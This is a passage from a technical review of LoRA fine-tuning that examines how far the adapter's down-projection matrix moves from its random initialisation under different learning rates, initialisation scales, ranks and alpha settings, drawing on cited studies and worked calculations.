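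The starting entries of A shrink as 1/√n, as does the highest learning rate that the usual initialization tolerates, so at that rate init_A/LR_A is a small constant that doesn't depend on width. A few steps in a consistent direction would then replace A0. At a rate of 1/n, the number of steps needed grows with √n and is 37 in a layer with 4,096 inputs. In theory, then, a large enough shared learning rate makes A learn, and its learned features dominate the random ones.

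Synthetic tests at widths from 128 to 8,192 supported the theory. Above a width of about 512, the best learning rate was higher when A started at random, as is usual, than when B did. At 8,192, Ax was also much larger with the random start for A. But the best rate lay between 1/n and 1/√n, possibly reflecting a tradeoff between faster learning and the growth of Ax.

The language-model results agree less consistently. On MNLI, RoBERTa-large reached 90.69 per cent with A random (the usual start) at a best learning rate of 0.00008, and 89.47 per cent with B random at 0.00001. On QNLI, the usual start also scored higher, but both starts had the same best learning rate. The best rates were also equal when Llama-7b was trained on Flan-v2.

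Even the higher MNLI rate, 0.00008, is small by the theory's standards. RoBERTa-large's layers have width 1,024, so 1/√n is 0.031 and 1/n is 0.00098. With the default uniform start, init_A/LR_A is about 225 steps at this rate. The prediction that A0 disappears within a few steps applies to rates hundreds of times higher than the one that worked best.

The study may also help explain why some of the reversed runs by Zhu and colleagues scored poorly with B set to random uniform values. The learning rate they published for GLUE, 0.0005, is 50 times the best rate that Hayou and colleagues found for a random B on MNLI. This may have made the problem of B's large starting values worse, because the theory implies that a high rate for A is riskier when B is larger.

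### How much of the output still comes from A0

Accuracy doesn't show how far A has moved. Liao and Yu (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates*, came closer by measuring how much of the adapter's output still passes through the random start. Their decomposition is exact:

BAx = BA0x + B(A − A0)x

They call BA0x the initialisation noise and B(A − A0)x the signal. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3-8B from the standard start, the initialisation noise dominated in both models. This is good evidence that the random start can keep shaping what an adapter does in a modern language model.

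The word "noise" is misleading here because BA0x contains whatever B has learned. If A stays frozen at A0, the entire output is noise by this definition, yet frozen-A adapters often score as well as ordinary ones. The result means that the adapter responds to inputs mostly through randomly chosen directions, not that its responses are random. The part of the output that comes from changes in A could still be essential to a particular behaviour, even when it is the smaller part.

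A higher LoRA+ ratio doesn't in itself make A more informative, because B multiplies both parts of the decomposition and a higher learning rate for B enlarges them together. Their balance depends directly on A's learning rate, the number of steps and the size of A0. A higher rate for B can change that balance only indirectly, by altering A's gradients or when training stops.

Liao and Yu derive a formula for how fast the learned part should grow relative to the random part. If A's steps all line up with the input and its starting entries have a standard deviation of 1/√n, the learned part divided by the random part is roughly nη_A times the number of steps. Their accuracy tests on Llama 3-8B used a learning rate of 0.00001 for A. At that rate and a width of 4,096, the two parts should be equal after about 24 steps. Unless the decomposition runs used a much lower rate, the continued dominance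 of A0 suggests that A's steps mostly cancelled or pointed away from the inputs. Liao and Yu found that alignment in ordinary batches varied between parts of the model and during training.

The proposed smaller start, Init[A²], gives A's entries a standard deviation of 1/n instead of 1/√n and keeps B at zero. At a width of 4,096, this makes A's starting values (A0) 64 times smaller. At a learning rate of 0.00001 for A, init_A/LR_A falls from about 1,560 steps to 24. With this smaller start, the learned part dominated the output in both Llama models, which raising B's learning rate can't achieve directly.

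Init[A²] modestly improved Llama 3-8B's accuracy on arithmetic problems, from 76.4 per cent with the standard start to 77.5 per cent, with B's learning rate set to 200 times A's and each method at its best alpha/r. The improvement in stability was clearer: in tests with ratios from 1 to 4,000, training from the standard start collapsed at high ratios when the rank or the starting scale was large, whereas Init[A²] worked over a much wider range. Most of these ratio tests were single runs, and all the language-model training was supervised.

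### Making A0 larger instead

In *Normalized Low-Rank Adaptation*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2026) changed the size of A0 in the opposite direction and also reported better results. Their method, NoRA, scales every column of A to length 1. Column j holds the r weights through which input feature j enters the adapter. At the first step, the change in the layer's weights for that feature is its full gradient times the squared length of column j, plus contributions from other features. The squared lengths therefore act as separate learning rates for the input features.

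With the default start at rank 16, these squared lengths average 0.0013 and vary randomly by about 22 per cent between columns. NoRA sets them all to 1, which raises the typical entry of A from 0.009 to 0.25. If A's learning rate stays at 0.0002, init_A/LR_A rises from 45 steps to 1,250. By this calculation, A should stay near its start for much longer.

Normalising A only once, at initialisation, and then training it as usual kept most of the benefit. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the early phase of training, when A0 alone determines what B can learn from. They also tried a non-random start, with A made of identity matrices placed side by side, so that each row adds up every r-th input feature. This worked about as well as a normalised random A, so the size of the columns seems to matter more than their random directions.

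A smaller A0 and a larger one can both help, because the size of A0 affects the first updates to the layer as well as how long A takes to transform. Liao and Yu combined their small A0 with a much higher learning rate for B, which restores the size of those first updates, while NoRA enlarges them by using a larger A0. So neither gain shows whether an adapter works better when A learns more or less.

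Some gains of this kind may come from the choice of learning rate rather than the method. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 papers on LoRA and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. They tuned ordinary LoRA and nine variants on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. In one comparison, on mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B at rank 128, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 percentage points of each other, although PiSSA needed a learning rate about a tenth of LoRA's.

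The nine variants don't include LoRA+, Init[A²] or NoRA. The LoRA+ experiments did search over shared rates, which makes their gains harder to dismiss, but Thinking Machines couldn't improve on equal rates in its own experiments. The comparison is more useful for understanding A, because several variants start from something other than random numbers. For example, PiSSA starts from the pretrained weights, and LoRA-GA starts from the gradient on the task's data. If such different starts lead to nearly the same accuracy once Lee and colleagues tune the learning rate, accuracy is a poor guide to whether the trained A is random, inherited from the model or learned from the task.

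## Does long training move the down-projection?

By the earlier drift formula, 10,000 Adam steps at an ordinary learning rate could carry the down-projection A far from its random start, A0, even if the steps were pure noise. There seems to be no published curve of A's similarity to A0 beyond a few thousand steps. The available evidence is partial measurements of A and experiments that freeze A and compare scores, which address separate questions, as the first section explained. Cosines and drifts that no paper reports are calculations.

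### Signs that A has moved

The runs in which researchers compared A with its starting value were short. Ban and Ji's two-client runs lasted roughly 70 to 140 steps, and Yin and colleagues measured A only after training on a few examples per task. Liu and colleagues plot subspace overlap during training, but for the weight change BA rather than for A alone.

*When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* trained rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.1 8B on 128 worked answers at a learning rate of 0.0002. The down-projection A started about 17 times smaller than usual, along directions in which the layer's inputs vary strongly. After 48 steps, the median A was 5.7 times its starting length. Its effective rank, which is 8 when all eight singular values are equal and 1 when one dominates, had fallen to about 2 on arithmetic problems and 1.5 on yes/no questions.

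Steps with random signs would have stretched A only about 2.5 times and left the effective rank near 8, so the rows of A were moving together, in one or two directions. These may be directions in which the inputs are large, and the two measurements don't show whether the directions lay inside the starting row space. The movement was still fast. Added to an A0 of the usual size, it would be a drift of about a third of that size, and the cosine with A0 would still be about 0.95.

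In the same paper's classification runs, A's norm stayed within about 5 per cent of its starting value for the first three epochs. The paper presents this as evidence that A moves slowly, but A can change direction with little change in its norm. A drift at right angles to A0, 32 per cent as large as A0 itself, would increase the norm by only 5 per cent.

*LoRA-FA* (2023) examined A's entries during ordinary LoRA training of LLaMA3-8B. The entries started with a uniform distribution and tended to shift towards a Gaussian, while keeping some features of the original distribution. The shift was strongest in the last matrix of each feed-forward block, where the trained entries looked Gaussian whichever distribution they had started from.

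This suggests a large drift in that layer. Excess kurtosis, a measure of a distribution's shape, is −1.2 for uniform values and 0 for Gaussian ones. Adding Gaussian drift 30 per cent as large as A0 raises it only to −1.0, while drift as large as A0 raises it to −0.3. So if A started uniform and came to look Gaussian, its cosine with A0 had probably fallen to about 0.7 or lower. According to the earlier calculation for wide layers, A should also change fastest in this layer. But the Gaussian shape isn't evidence of learning, since a random walk would also produce it.

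*LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) compared whole weight changes from runs with different seeds on the same model and task, in layers with 768 inputs, and found a mean absolute cosine of 0.424. If each run's A had stayed at its independent random start, the cosine between two changes could not have exceeded the cosine of the smallest angle between their row spaces, whatever B had learned. That limit is about 0.20 at rank 8, 0.29 at rank 16 and 0.40 at rank 32. The measured cosine is higher than all three, so at any of these ranks A must have moved towards input directions that the runs had in common.

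*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) explains that such similarities should be positive on average because runs on the same model and task descend the same initial gradient. It derives this for gradient flow with a fixed gradient and doesn't claim this for the final result of AdamW training. The shared gradient explains the sign of the similarity but not its size, since adapters with frozen A also share a gradient, yet their updates after one SGD step would have a cosine of only about 0.01 at rank 8.

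A cosine of 0.424 between weight changes is compatible with an A that looks almost unchanged. Suppose that at rank 8, A drifts in each run by 30 per cent of A0's length, entirely along one shared input direction, and B weights A's rows in proportion to how far they moved. The shared direction then makes up 42 per cent of the weight change's squared size, although the cosine between A and A0 is still 0.96. This would also fit the finding by Zhu and colleagues that A matrices from different seeds are dissimilar, because their score averages over all directions in the row space, and one shared direction out of eight raises that average by at most 0.125.

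### What freezing A costs in long runs

*LoRA-FA* froze A to save memory. To compute A's gradient, the software has to store the layer's full input until it works backwards through the model. Computing B's gradient requires only the r numbers in Ax for each token (a word or piece of a word). With 8,192 tokens, 4,096 input values per token and rank 16, freezing A reduces the stored numbers from 33.6 million to about 131,000.

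If A hardly moves, freezing it should barely reduce performance, even with more data, because the frozen-A and trained-A runs would both be fitting B to nearly the same r measurements of the input. A performance gap that widens with data would mean that moving A provides a gain that further training of B can't. That would be direct evidence against the claim that a random A is good enough, but weaker evidence against the claim that A stays near A0, since a small shift in the right direction can be enough to produce the gain.

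The gap could also widen because the frozen adapter has about half as many trainable parameters and runs out of capacity sooner. A fair test would add a frozen adapter with twice the rank and tune the learning rate separately for each version. No published study seems to have run this test on growing amounts of the same data. Zhu and colleagues found a gap of only 0.2 points on MNLI, their largest GLUE task.

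The long runs by Yin and colleagues are the most useful comparison in modern language models. They trained rank-32 adapters on 170,000 commonsense questions for three epochs with a batch size of 16, or about 31,900 steps. They also trained rank-8 adapters for SigLIP-2, an image and text model, on 19 image tasks with 1,000 examples each, for up to about 1,600 steps. Their method, IPA, starts A from the directions in which the layer's inputs vary most. The table gives average accuracies.

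| Model | Learning rate | LoRA, A frozen | LoRA, A trained | IPA, A frozen | IPA, A trained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0003 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.0001 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.0001 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 87.7 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.0001 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 82.0 | 83.6 |
| SigLIP-2 (images) | 0.001 | 70.7 | 74.7 | 73.7 | 76.5 |

Training A raised LoRA's average in every model, but the gain didn't vary consistently with the length of the run. It ranged from 0.5 to 3.8 points with the same questions and number of steps, and was about 4 points in the much shorter image runs. The image runs differ in too many other ways to show that longer training shrinks the gain.

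The number for Llama-2 may overstate how much the model needs a trained A. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, averaged only 50.7 per cent on Llama-2 with A frozen. It scored 12.8 per cent on HellaSwag, about half the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. A random projection that only lost information shouldn't do worse than guessing, so the frozen runs on this model may have had trouble with the shared learning rate or the answer format.

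A single test can also dominate these averages. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Qwen-2.5 scored 62.8 per cent with LoRA's A frozen and 63.5 with it trained. In the few-label study, runs that gave the same answer to every BoolQ question scored 62.2. So neither version learned much from this task, even though one of them trained A for more than 30,000 steps. IPA reached 73.3 per cent with A frozen, and BoolQ accounts for almost all of its average lead over fully trained LoRA on Qwen. DoRA with a trained A reached 74.5, so a random start didn't rule out a higher score.

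Yin and colleagues don't report how far A moved in these runs. They used Adam with a learning rate that decayed linearly after a warm-up. If every step had a random sign, the cosine between A and A0 in layers with 4,096 inputs would end at about 0.66 for Llama-3 and 0.28 for Llama-2. Any consistent movement would lower these values. For Llama-3, A probably moved far from A0, yet freezing it lowered the score by only half a point. The similarity near 1 that they found in few-shot runs shouldn't be assumed for runs of this length.

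In *CARE-LoRA*, Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026) argue that LoRA-FA's main weakness is that freezing A confines every update to the row space of A0. Their method keeps Ax, as LoRA-FA does, along with a small matrix that reconstructs an approximate input from it. They fit this matrix to each batch by least squares and use the reconstructed input to estimate A's gradient, while B's gradient stays exact. At equal rank, the method's average score was 4.3 points higher than LoRA-FA's on GLUE and 7.4 points higher on SuperGLUE, a harder collection of comprehension tests, with less than 1 per cent more memory.

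The estimated gradient shows what kind of movement was enough. If one ignores a small term that keeps the calculation stable, it has the form

KAΣ

where Σ describes how strongly the batch's inputs vary in each direction and K is an r × r matrix that carries the error signal. Multiplying A by Σ pulls its rows towards the strongest input directions. The task affects only how K mixes the r resulting rows. Zhang and colleagues show that such a step will normally change the row space of A, except in special cases such as inputs that vary equally in all directions. They don't derive how far it moves over a run.

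The 4.3-point improvement on GLUE is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' finding that training only B matched ordinary LoRA there. The two comparisons may differ in the model, the learning rate and the frozen matrix. Zhu and colleagues froze an A whose rows have length 1, compared with about 0.58 under the usual initialization, and longer rows make B learn faster at the same learning rate. Some of the improvement could therefore come from how LoRA-FA was set up, and the rest from training A.

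### Does the starting direction wear off?

Another way to study long training is to change where A starts. If the starting direction still affects the final result, training has not fully made up for it. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* tested this with PivotLoRA, which starts A's rows in the strongest directions of the inputs at the positions the model uses for its prediction. After three epochs, PivotLoRA rewrites the adapter so that A's rows are perpendicular and of length 1, without changing BA.

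| Model and training data | Average lead over ordinary LoRA, in points |
|---|---:|
| BERT-base, 16 to 64 labelled examples | 6.9 |
| BERT-base, 128 or 256 examples | 3.2 |
| BERT-base, full training sets | 0.4 |
| Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, 64 examples | 3.8 |
| Llama-2 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, 256 examples | 0.4 |

PivotLoRA's lead over ordinary LoRA nearly disappeared on the full training sets, where it was ahead on only three of the six tasks in runs with a single seed. Part of its lead with few labels came from the learning rate. On three tasks with 64 examples, the lead shrank from 13.9 to 4.5 points when each method used the best of three learning rates.

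The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of longer training, because each few-label BERT run lasted 15 epochs with a batch size of 16, so 64 examples gave 60 steps and 256 gave 240. The experiment also doesn't show why ordinary LoRA caught up. Training may have moved A away from its random start and toward useful input directions, or it may have adjusted B to extract what the task needs from random directions, which becomes easier with more examples.

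The way the BERT code initialized A makes the second explanation plausible. The code stored A transposed, so the usual rule scaled its starting values by the rank instead of the layer's width. A's entries therefore started with a standard deviation of about 0.2, ten times the normal value. At a learning rate of 0.0002, init_A/LR_A was about 1,020 steps. If the full-data runs used the same initialization and batch size, one epoch of MNLI took about 24,500 steps, and steps with random signs would have left A's cosine with A0 at 0.99. Steps in a consistent direction could still have replaced A0 in that time. So the disadvantage of a random start could have faded while A was still close to A0.

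Yin and colleagues compared both starting points with A frozen and with A trained. With A frozen, only B can compensate for a poor start, and IPA led LoRA by 6.2 points on Llama-2, 0.6 on Llama-3, 1.9 on Qwen, 0.7 on Gemma and 3.0 on the image tasks. With A trained, the leads fell to 3.5, 0.4, 1.4, 0.5 and 1.8 points, as one would expect if A's movement makes up for part of a poor start. But the smallest drops are only 0.2 points, and IPA also used a different scaling factor from LoRA, so the lead doesn't measure the effect of direction alone.

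After about 31,900 steps, LoRA still hadn't fully caught up on any of the four language models. Training can move A far from A0 without aligning it with the directions that would have been the best starting point.

### When an adapter runs out of room

Training may also push A harder in its later stages, as the adapter runs out of capacity. Thinking Machines trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 for one epoch on Tulu3, a collection of instructions and answers, and on part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning examples. At high rank, the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, as it did in full fine-tuning. Adapters of low and medium rank followed the same line at first but then improved more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner at lower ranks.

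While an adapter has unused rank, it can add a new response to the input by using another of its r directions, and a random direction may be good enough. Once all r are in use, turning a row of A towards a better input direction is one of the few ways left to lower the loss. B is also large by then, so each step in A has more effect. A low-rank adapter should therefore depend more on changes to A after it falls behind than before. This is an inference from the curves, since Thinking Machines didn't compare A with A0 during training. Each curve also shows the lowest loss across all learning rates at every step, so its early and late parts can come from different runs.

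Falling behind doesn't by itself show that A has learned anything, because an adapter with frozen A would also run out of capacity, though it should do so sooner. Thinking Machines cites earlier work on synthetic data in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and puts the loss on typical language data at around 1 bit per token. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, so it could memorise roughly 6 million tokens. A holds about 47 per cent of those parameters, and if they stayed random, the limit would be closer to 3 million tokens. These are rough figures, and learning that carries over to new text needs less capacity than memorising.

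Repeating the rank sweep with A frozen would test this. If frozen adapters fall behind at the same step as trained ones of equal rank, A's parameters add little capacity when trained. If a frozen adapter needs about twice the rank to keep up for as long, the trained A stores roughly as much as B.

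## Do rank and alpha change the answer?

Under Adam, rank and alpha have little direct effect on how fast the down-projection A leaves its random start, A0. They matter mainly because they change which learning rate suits the adapter, and the learning rate sets the size of A's steps. A higher rank also gives A more rows, so a random A lets through more of the input and needs to move less. The calculations below assume a layer with 4,096 inputs, the default uniform start and a constant learning rate of 0.0002, unless stated otherwise.

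### Two scaling rules

Standard LoRA multiplies BA by alpha/r, while rank-stabilised LoRA multiplies it by alpha/√r. With alpha at 32, raising the rank from 16 to 256 lowers the standard multiplier from 2 to 0.125 and the rank-stabilised multiplier from 8 to 2.

Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, proposed the second rule so that neither the adapter's outputs nor the gradients it passes back would vanish or explode as the rank grows. The reasoning starts from the first section's formula for the first SGD step, which changes the layer's weights by −ηγ²GA0ᵀA0, where γ is the multiplier, η the learning rate and G the full gradient. If A's starting entries have variance σ², then A0ᵀA0 averages rσ² times the identity matrix, because each of the r rows contributes σ². The average change is therefore

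−ηγ²rσ²G

The change the adapter makes stays the same size at every rank only if the square of its scaling factor, γ², shrinks as 1/r, so γ must shrink as 1/√r. Under the standard rule, γ = α/r, the change shrinks as 1/r when α is fixed, so high-rank adapters learn slowly.

Kalajdzievski trained adapters for Llama 2 at ranks from 4 to 2,048. Under the standard scaling rule, raising the rank barely improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but under the new rule perplexity improved with rank. Even with the best learning rate from a sweep, a rank-4 adapter had a perplexity of 1.863, against 1.836 for a high-rank adapter under the new rule.

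The proof implies that after any fixed number of SGD steps, A equals A0 times (1 + O(γ²)). Both scaling rules shrink γ as the rank grows, so A's relative drift vanishes. But this depends on A's gradient shrinking with γ, and Adam cancels that factor. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect a high-rank A to stay near A0 in an ordinary run. Kalajdzievski didn't compare trained A matrices with A0.

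Adam also changes the argument about scaling. Thinking Machines treats BA as a sum of r rank-1 parts, each made from one column of B and one row of A. At the first step, every part changes by the same amount on average, whatever the rank. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the learning curves start out the same at every rank. In Thinking Machines' runs, the gap between ranks 16 and 256 was tiny at first and grew later. Kalajdzievski took similar results across ranks as a sign of stunted learning, but Thinking Machines finds them convenient because one learning rate then suits nearly every rank.

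### What alpha does to A

Raising alpha fourfold also raises the gradient of A fourfold, but Adam divides the factor out, so A's steps stay the same size while the adapter's effect on the model grows. If the user cuts both learning rates fourfold to compensate, A moves four times more slowly relative to its starting values. The table also covers a sixteenfold rise, which results from switching from the standard scaling rule to the rank-stabilised one at rank 256. The cosines assume steps with random signs.

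| Multiplier | Both learning rates | First updates to the layer | init_A/LR_A | Cosine with A0 after 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 0.0002 | 1 | 45 steps | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| × 4 | 0.0002 | × 4 | 45 steps | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| × 4 | 0.00005 | 1 | 180 steps | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| × 16 | 0.0002 | × 16 | 45 steps | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| × 16 | 0.00005 | × 4 | 180 steps | 0.98 | 0.87 |
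| × 16 | 0.0000125 | 1 | 722 steps | 0.999 | 0.99 |

A larger alpha could still affect A indirectly. The model changes faster, so later gradients differ, and the run may need fewer steps.

Alpha therefore affects A differently from the learning rate. By the parameter invariance described earlier, a fourfold rise in alpha has exactly the same effect as doubling both learning rates and A's starting values. Doubling the learning rate alone halves the number of steps it takes to replace A0, while raising alpha alone leaves that number unchanged. Lee and colleagues kept alpha fixed in their comparison of LoRA variants, partly because theoretical work suggested that tuning the learning rate is equivalent to tuning the scaling factor, but that equivalence can't be exact for A.

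*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports joint sweeps of alpha, rank and learning rate on two Llama 3 models and two datasets. As alpha rose, the best learning rate and the lowest loss achieved both fell. For the 1-billion-parameter model with alpha at 16, the best LoRA rate was roughly ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning (0.00002). When LoRA used the full fine-tuning rate, the best alpha grew roughly with √r, where r is the rank, and the paper recommends setting alpha to 256√r for language models.

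At rank 16 this means an alpha of 1,024. That is 64 times larger than an alpha of 16, but the learning rate falls only about tenfold. A then needs about 450 steps in a consistent direction, instead of 45, to replace its starting values. After 10,000 random-sign steps, its cosine with A0 would be 0.98 instead of 0.41. An adapter trained by this recipe should keep much more of its random start than one trained with a small alpha and a high learning rate.

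The paper explains the advantage of a large alpha by splitting each training step as the LoRA+ theory does. It calls BΔA + ΔBA the signal and ΔBΔA the drift, which is different from the drift of A from A0. Under Adam, the signal grows with alpha times the learning rate, and ΔBΔA grows with alpha times the square of the learning rate. A large alpha with a small learning rate therefore gives the same signal with a smaller ΔBΔA, which is not guaranteed to point in a direction that lowers the loss.

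One of the paper's experiments trained Qwen 2.5-Math-7B on 350,000 reasoning examples for one epoch, about 2,700 steps. One version multiplied the base learning rate of 0.00004 by ten, and the other kept the base rate and used the large alpha. At rank 64 their average scores were almost the same, 39.6 and 39.4 per cent. If A took random-sign steps at a constant rate, its cosine with A0 in a layer with 3,584 inputs would end at 0.42 in the first version and 0.98 in the second. If A did move that differently, how close it stayed to A0 hardly affected the score. At rank 256 the large alpha did better, 42.8 against 40.9 per cent. A's slower movement may not be the reason, since the two versions also differed in the size of their early updates.

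Thinking Machines could not improve on an alpha of 32 in its experiments, so the size of the benefit from a large alpha is uncertain. Part of the reported gain also comes from comparing a large alpha with ordinary LoRA trained at too low a learning rate. On Llama 2-7B at rank 16, the large alpha scored 6.4 points higher than ordinary LoRA, but tuning alpha beat tuning the learning rate by only 1.3 points.

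### Which learning rate suits each rank

Because A's default starting scale doesn't depend on the rank, a rank-512 adapter should lose its starting values as fast as a rank-4 one at the same learning rate. In the Thinking Machines sweep from rank 1 to 512, with alpha fixed at 32, the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512 and was lower at rank 1. So in tuned runs under the standard rule, the ratio of A's starting scale to its learning rate (init_A/LR_A) should also vary by less than a factor of two over most of this range.

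Many people change alpha with the rank, though. Lee and colleagues report that it is common either to keep alpha at 32 or 64 for every rank or to set it to r or 2r. The second choice makes the multiplier 1 or 2 at every rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) works out how the best learning rate should change in each case. The last column of the table gives what its rules imply for A.

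| Scaling | Best learning rate grows as | Best rate from rank 16 to 256 | init_A/LR_A from rank 16 to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha/r, alpha fixed | constant | unchanged | unchanged |
| alpha/√r, alpha fixed | r^(−1/4) | halves | doubles |
| alpha proportional to r | r^(−1/2) | falls to a quarter | rises fourfold |

They tested the first and third rules on five models for text, images or both, trying learning rates a factor of two apart. With a fixed alpha, the best learning rates for different ranks were usually within a factor of two of each other. With a constant multiplier, the best rate fell steadily as the rank rose, roughly halving for each fourfold increase. Someone who sets alpha to 2r and tunes the learning rate should therefore find that A stays closer to its start at high rank, but only because the learning rate is lower.

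Chen and colleagues' formulas don't seem to support their further conclusion that, at high rank, changes to A contribute almost nothing and the adapter behaves as if A were still A0. The formulas split the change in the adapter's output at each step into a part due to A's step, which shrinks as 1/√r, and a part due to B's step, which doesn't shrink. But B's step acts on the current value of Ax, which includes all of A's earlier movement. In their theory, A0x stays around 1 for a layer of width n, while Ax grows to about √(n/r) with a constant multiplier and √n with the standard one. At width 4,096 and rank 256, Ax would therefore reach about 4 and 64, respectively, and most of B's input would come from A's movement.

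This agrees with Hayou and colleagues' earlier result that large shared learning rates let A's learned features dominate its random ones. The theory assumes training on a single example at the largest stable learning rate, so it probably overstates how fast A learns in practice. The experiments measured losses and task scores but did not measure changes in A.

By the same formulas, a frozen A with a constant multiplier needs a learning rate that falls as 1/r, to a quarter of its value each time rank quadruples. In the sweep it only halved, which fits an A that moves. This isn't proof, because batches of very different inputs might produce the same pattern with a frozen A. Repeating the sweep with A frozen would help distinguish these explanations.

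A higher rank makes A move away from its start much sooner if the software shrinks A's starting scale as rank grows. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* describes one such case, a Gaussian option in the Hugging Face library with a standard deviation of 1/r. At a learning rate of 0.0002, init_A/LR_A is then 312 steps at rank 16 but only 20 at rank 256. After 1,000 random-sign steps, the cosine between A and A0 would be 0.995 at rank 16 and 0.53 at rank 256.

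### How much of the input a random A covers

Rank also changes how much the adapter gains when A moves. If a task depends on one input direction, u, the cosine between u and its projection onto the row space of A0 is about √(r/d_in). At rank 16 the projection is almost unrelated to u, so turning a row of A towards u helps a great deal. It helps less at rank 512, where the projection already approximates u fairly well.

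| Rank | Share of input dimensions in the row space | Cosine of u with its projection | Signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.016 | 0.0002 |
| 16 | 0.4% | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 256 | 6.3% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 512 | 12.5% | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 4,096 | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |

The last column is the ratio r/(d_in + 1) mentioned earlier, from *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA*. The derivation starts with one row q of the full gradient. A frozen A0 turns q into γ²qA0ᵀA0, and the signal is the average of this over random draws of A0, γ²rσ²q. The random error around that average has an expected squared length of γ⁴σ⁴r(d_in + 1)‖q‖². Dividing the signal's squared length by the error's gives the ratio, and both γ and σ cancel. How faithfully a frozen random A passes on the gradient's direction therefore depends only on the rank and the layer's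 input width, not on alpha, the scaling rule or A's starting scale. The formula assumes that A0 is Gaussian, but this hardly matters, since a uniform start only changes d_in + 1 to d_in − 0.2.

The assumptions that A is frozen and that the gradient is independent of A0 matter more. The gradient is exactly independent of A0 only at the first step, because A0 affects the weights used to compute later gradients. The paper treats this dependence as weak because each machine takes only a few steps before drawing a new A. An ordinary run keeps the same A0 for thousands of steps, so the same random error recurs instead of averaging out. The formula no longer describes the adapter once A has moved far from A0.

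A low ratio is also less damaging than it sounds. At full rank the ratio is only about 1, even though a frozen A0 can then express any weight change. Error remains because a Gaussian matrix stretches some directions more than others. If A's rows were perpendicular and of equal length, the ratio would be r/(d_in − r), and there would be no error at full rank. The ratio also counts every input direction equally, whereas real inputs vary mostly along a few.

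So training A is less necessary at high rank, but Adam can still move A. Much of that movement could be noise that doesn't affect performance.

### What rank sweeps show about the trained matrices

In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained adapters with ranks up to the full width of the layer. They used two sizes of RoBERTa on three GLUE tasks and chose the best learning rate for each configuration. They measured the stable rank of the weight change BA, which is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm. Like the effective rank in the previous section, stable rank is close to 1 when one singular value is much larger than the rest.

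The stable rank of BA stayed in a narrow range even as r grew to the full width. Validation accuracy fell once the stable rank of the adapted weights, W + BA, passed a threshold that depended on the task and the model. A random A doesn't explain the narrow range, because a random square matrix of width 1,024 has a stable rank of about 256. Either B concentrated on a few patterns or A developed a few strong directions. Measuring BA doesn't show which happened, and Awofeso and colleagues didn't report the stable rank of A.

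Of these rank studies, only the original LoRA paper examined A itself. Hu and colleagues compared trained A matrices of rank 8 and rank 64 from GPT-3, mainly in the 48th of its 96 layers. They measured how much the leading input-side singular vectors of each matrix spanned the same directions. The two matrices shared the top direction, with a similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the others overlapped little. Two rank-64 runs with different seeds also shared several directions, more in the query matrices than the value matrices, while two random Gaussian matrices shared none.

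This is hard to reconcile with a purely random A. GPT-3's layers have 12,288 inputs, so two random directions would have an expected similarity of about 0.00008. Hu and colleagues suggest that the top direction is the most useful and that the rest may be mostly noise accumulated during training. Much of that noise could equally be left over from A0, which they didn't subtract.

A could still have looked almost unchanged by the usual measures, because a single learned direction has less effect on a whole-matrix score as rank rises. Suppose A drifts equally far in two runs, along one shared input direction, and otherwise keeps its own independent random start in each. For the two runs' top directions to reach a similarity of 0.5, the drift must be about 1.55 times the length of a starting row. At rank 8, that drift is 55 per cent of the size of A0, and the cosine with A0 falls to 0.88. At rank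 64, it is 19 per cent, and the cosine is 0.98. The shared direction also adds at most 0.125 to the average overlap between the two row spaces at rank 8, and at most 0.016 at rank 64.

The accuracy results fit the idea that one good direction per layer was often enough. When Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices, accuracy on MNLI was 91.3 per cent at rank 1 and 91.4 per cent at rank 64. On WikiSQL, where the model turns questions into database queries, it was 73.4 per cent at rank 1 and 73.5 per cent at rank 64. A random row of A covers one dimension of a 12,288-dimensional input space, so A probably had to learn its direction at rank 1, unless the many adapted layers made up for poor directions in each. The shared direction might also be the one in which the layer's inputs are strongest, whatever the task.

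## Does the finding hold under reinforcement learning?

The finding probably holds for runs of ordinary length. No published study appears to have compared the down-projection A with its random start, A0, after reinforcement learning (RL). But Liu and colleagues tracked A's row space from the fifth training step, and the learning rates that work in RL are so low that A is unlikely to move far. It is less clear whether RL depends on the small movement that does occur. Nearly all the evidence comes from RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a rule checks each answer, usually to a mathematics problem. The cosines with A0 below are calculations that assume Adam and the default uniform start.

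### What the two overlaps measure

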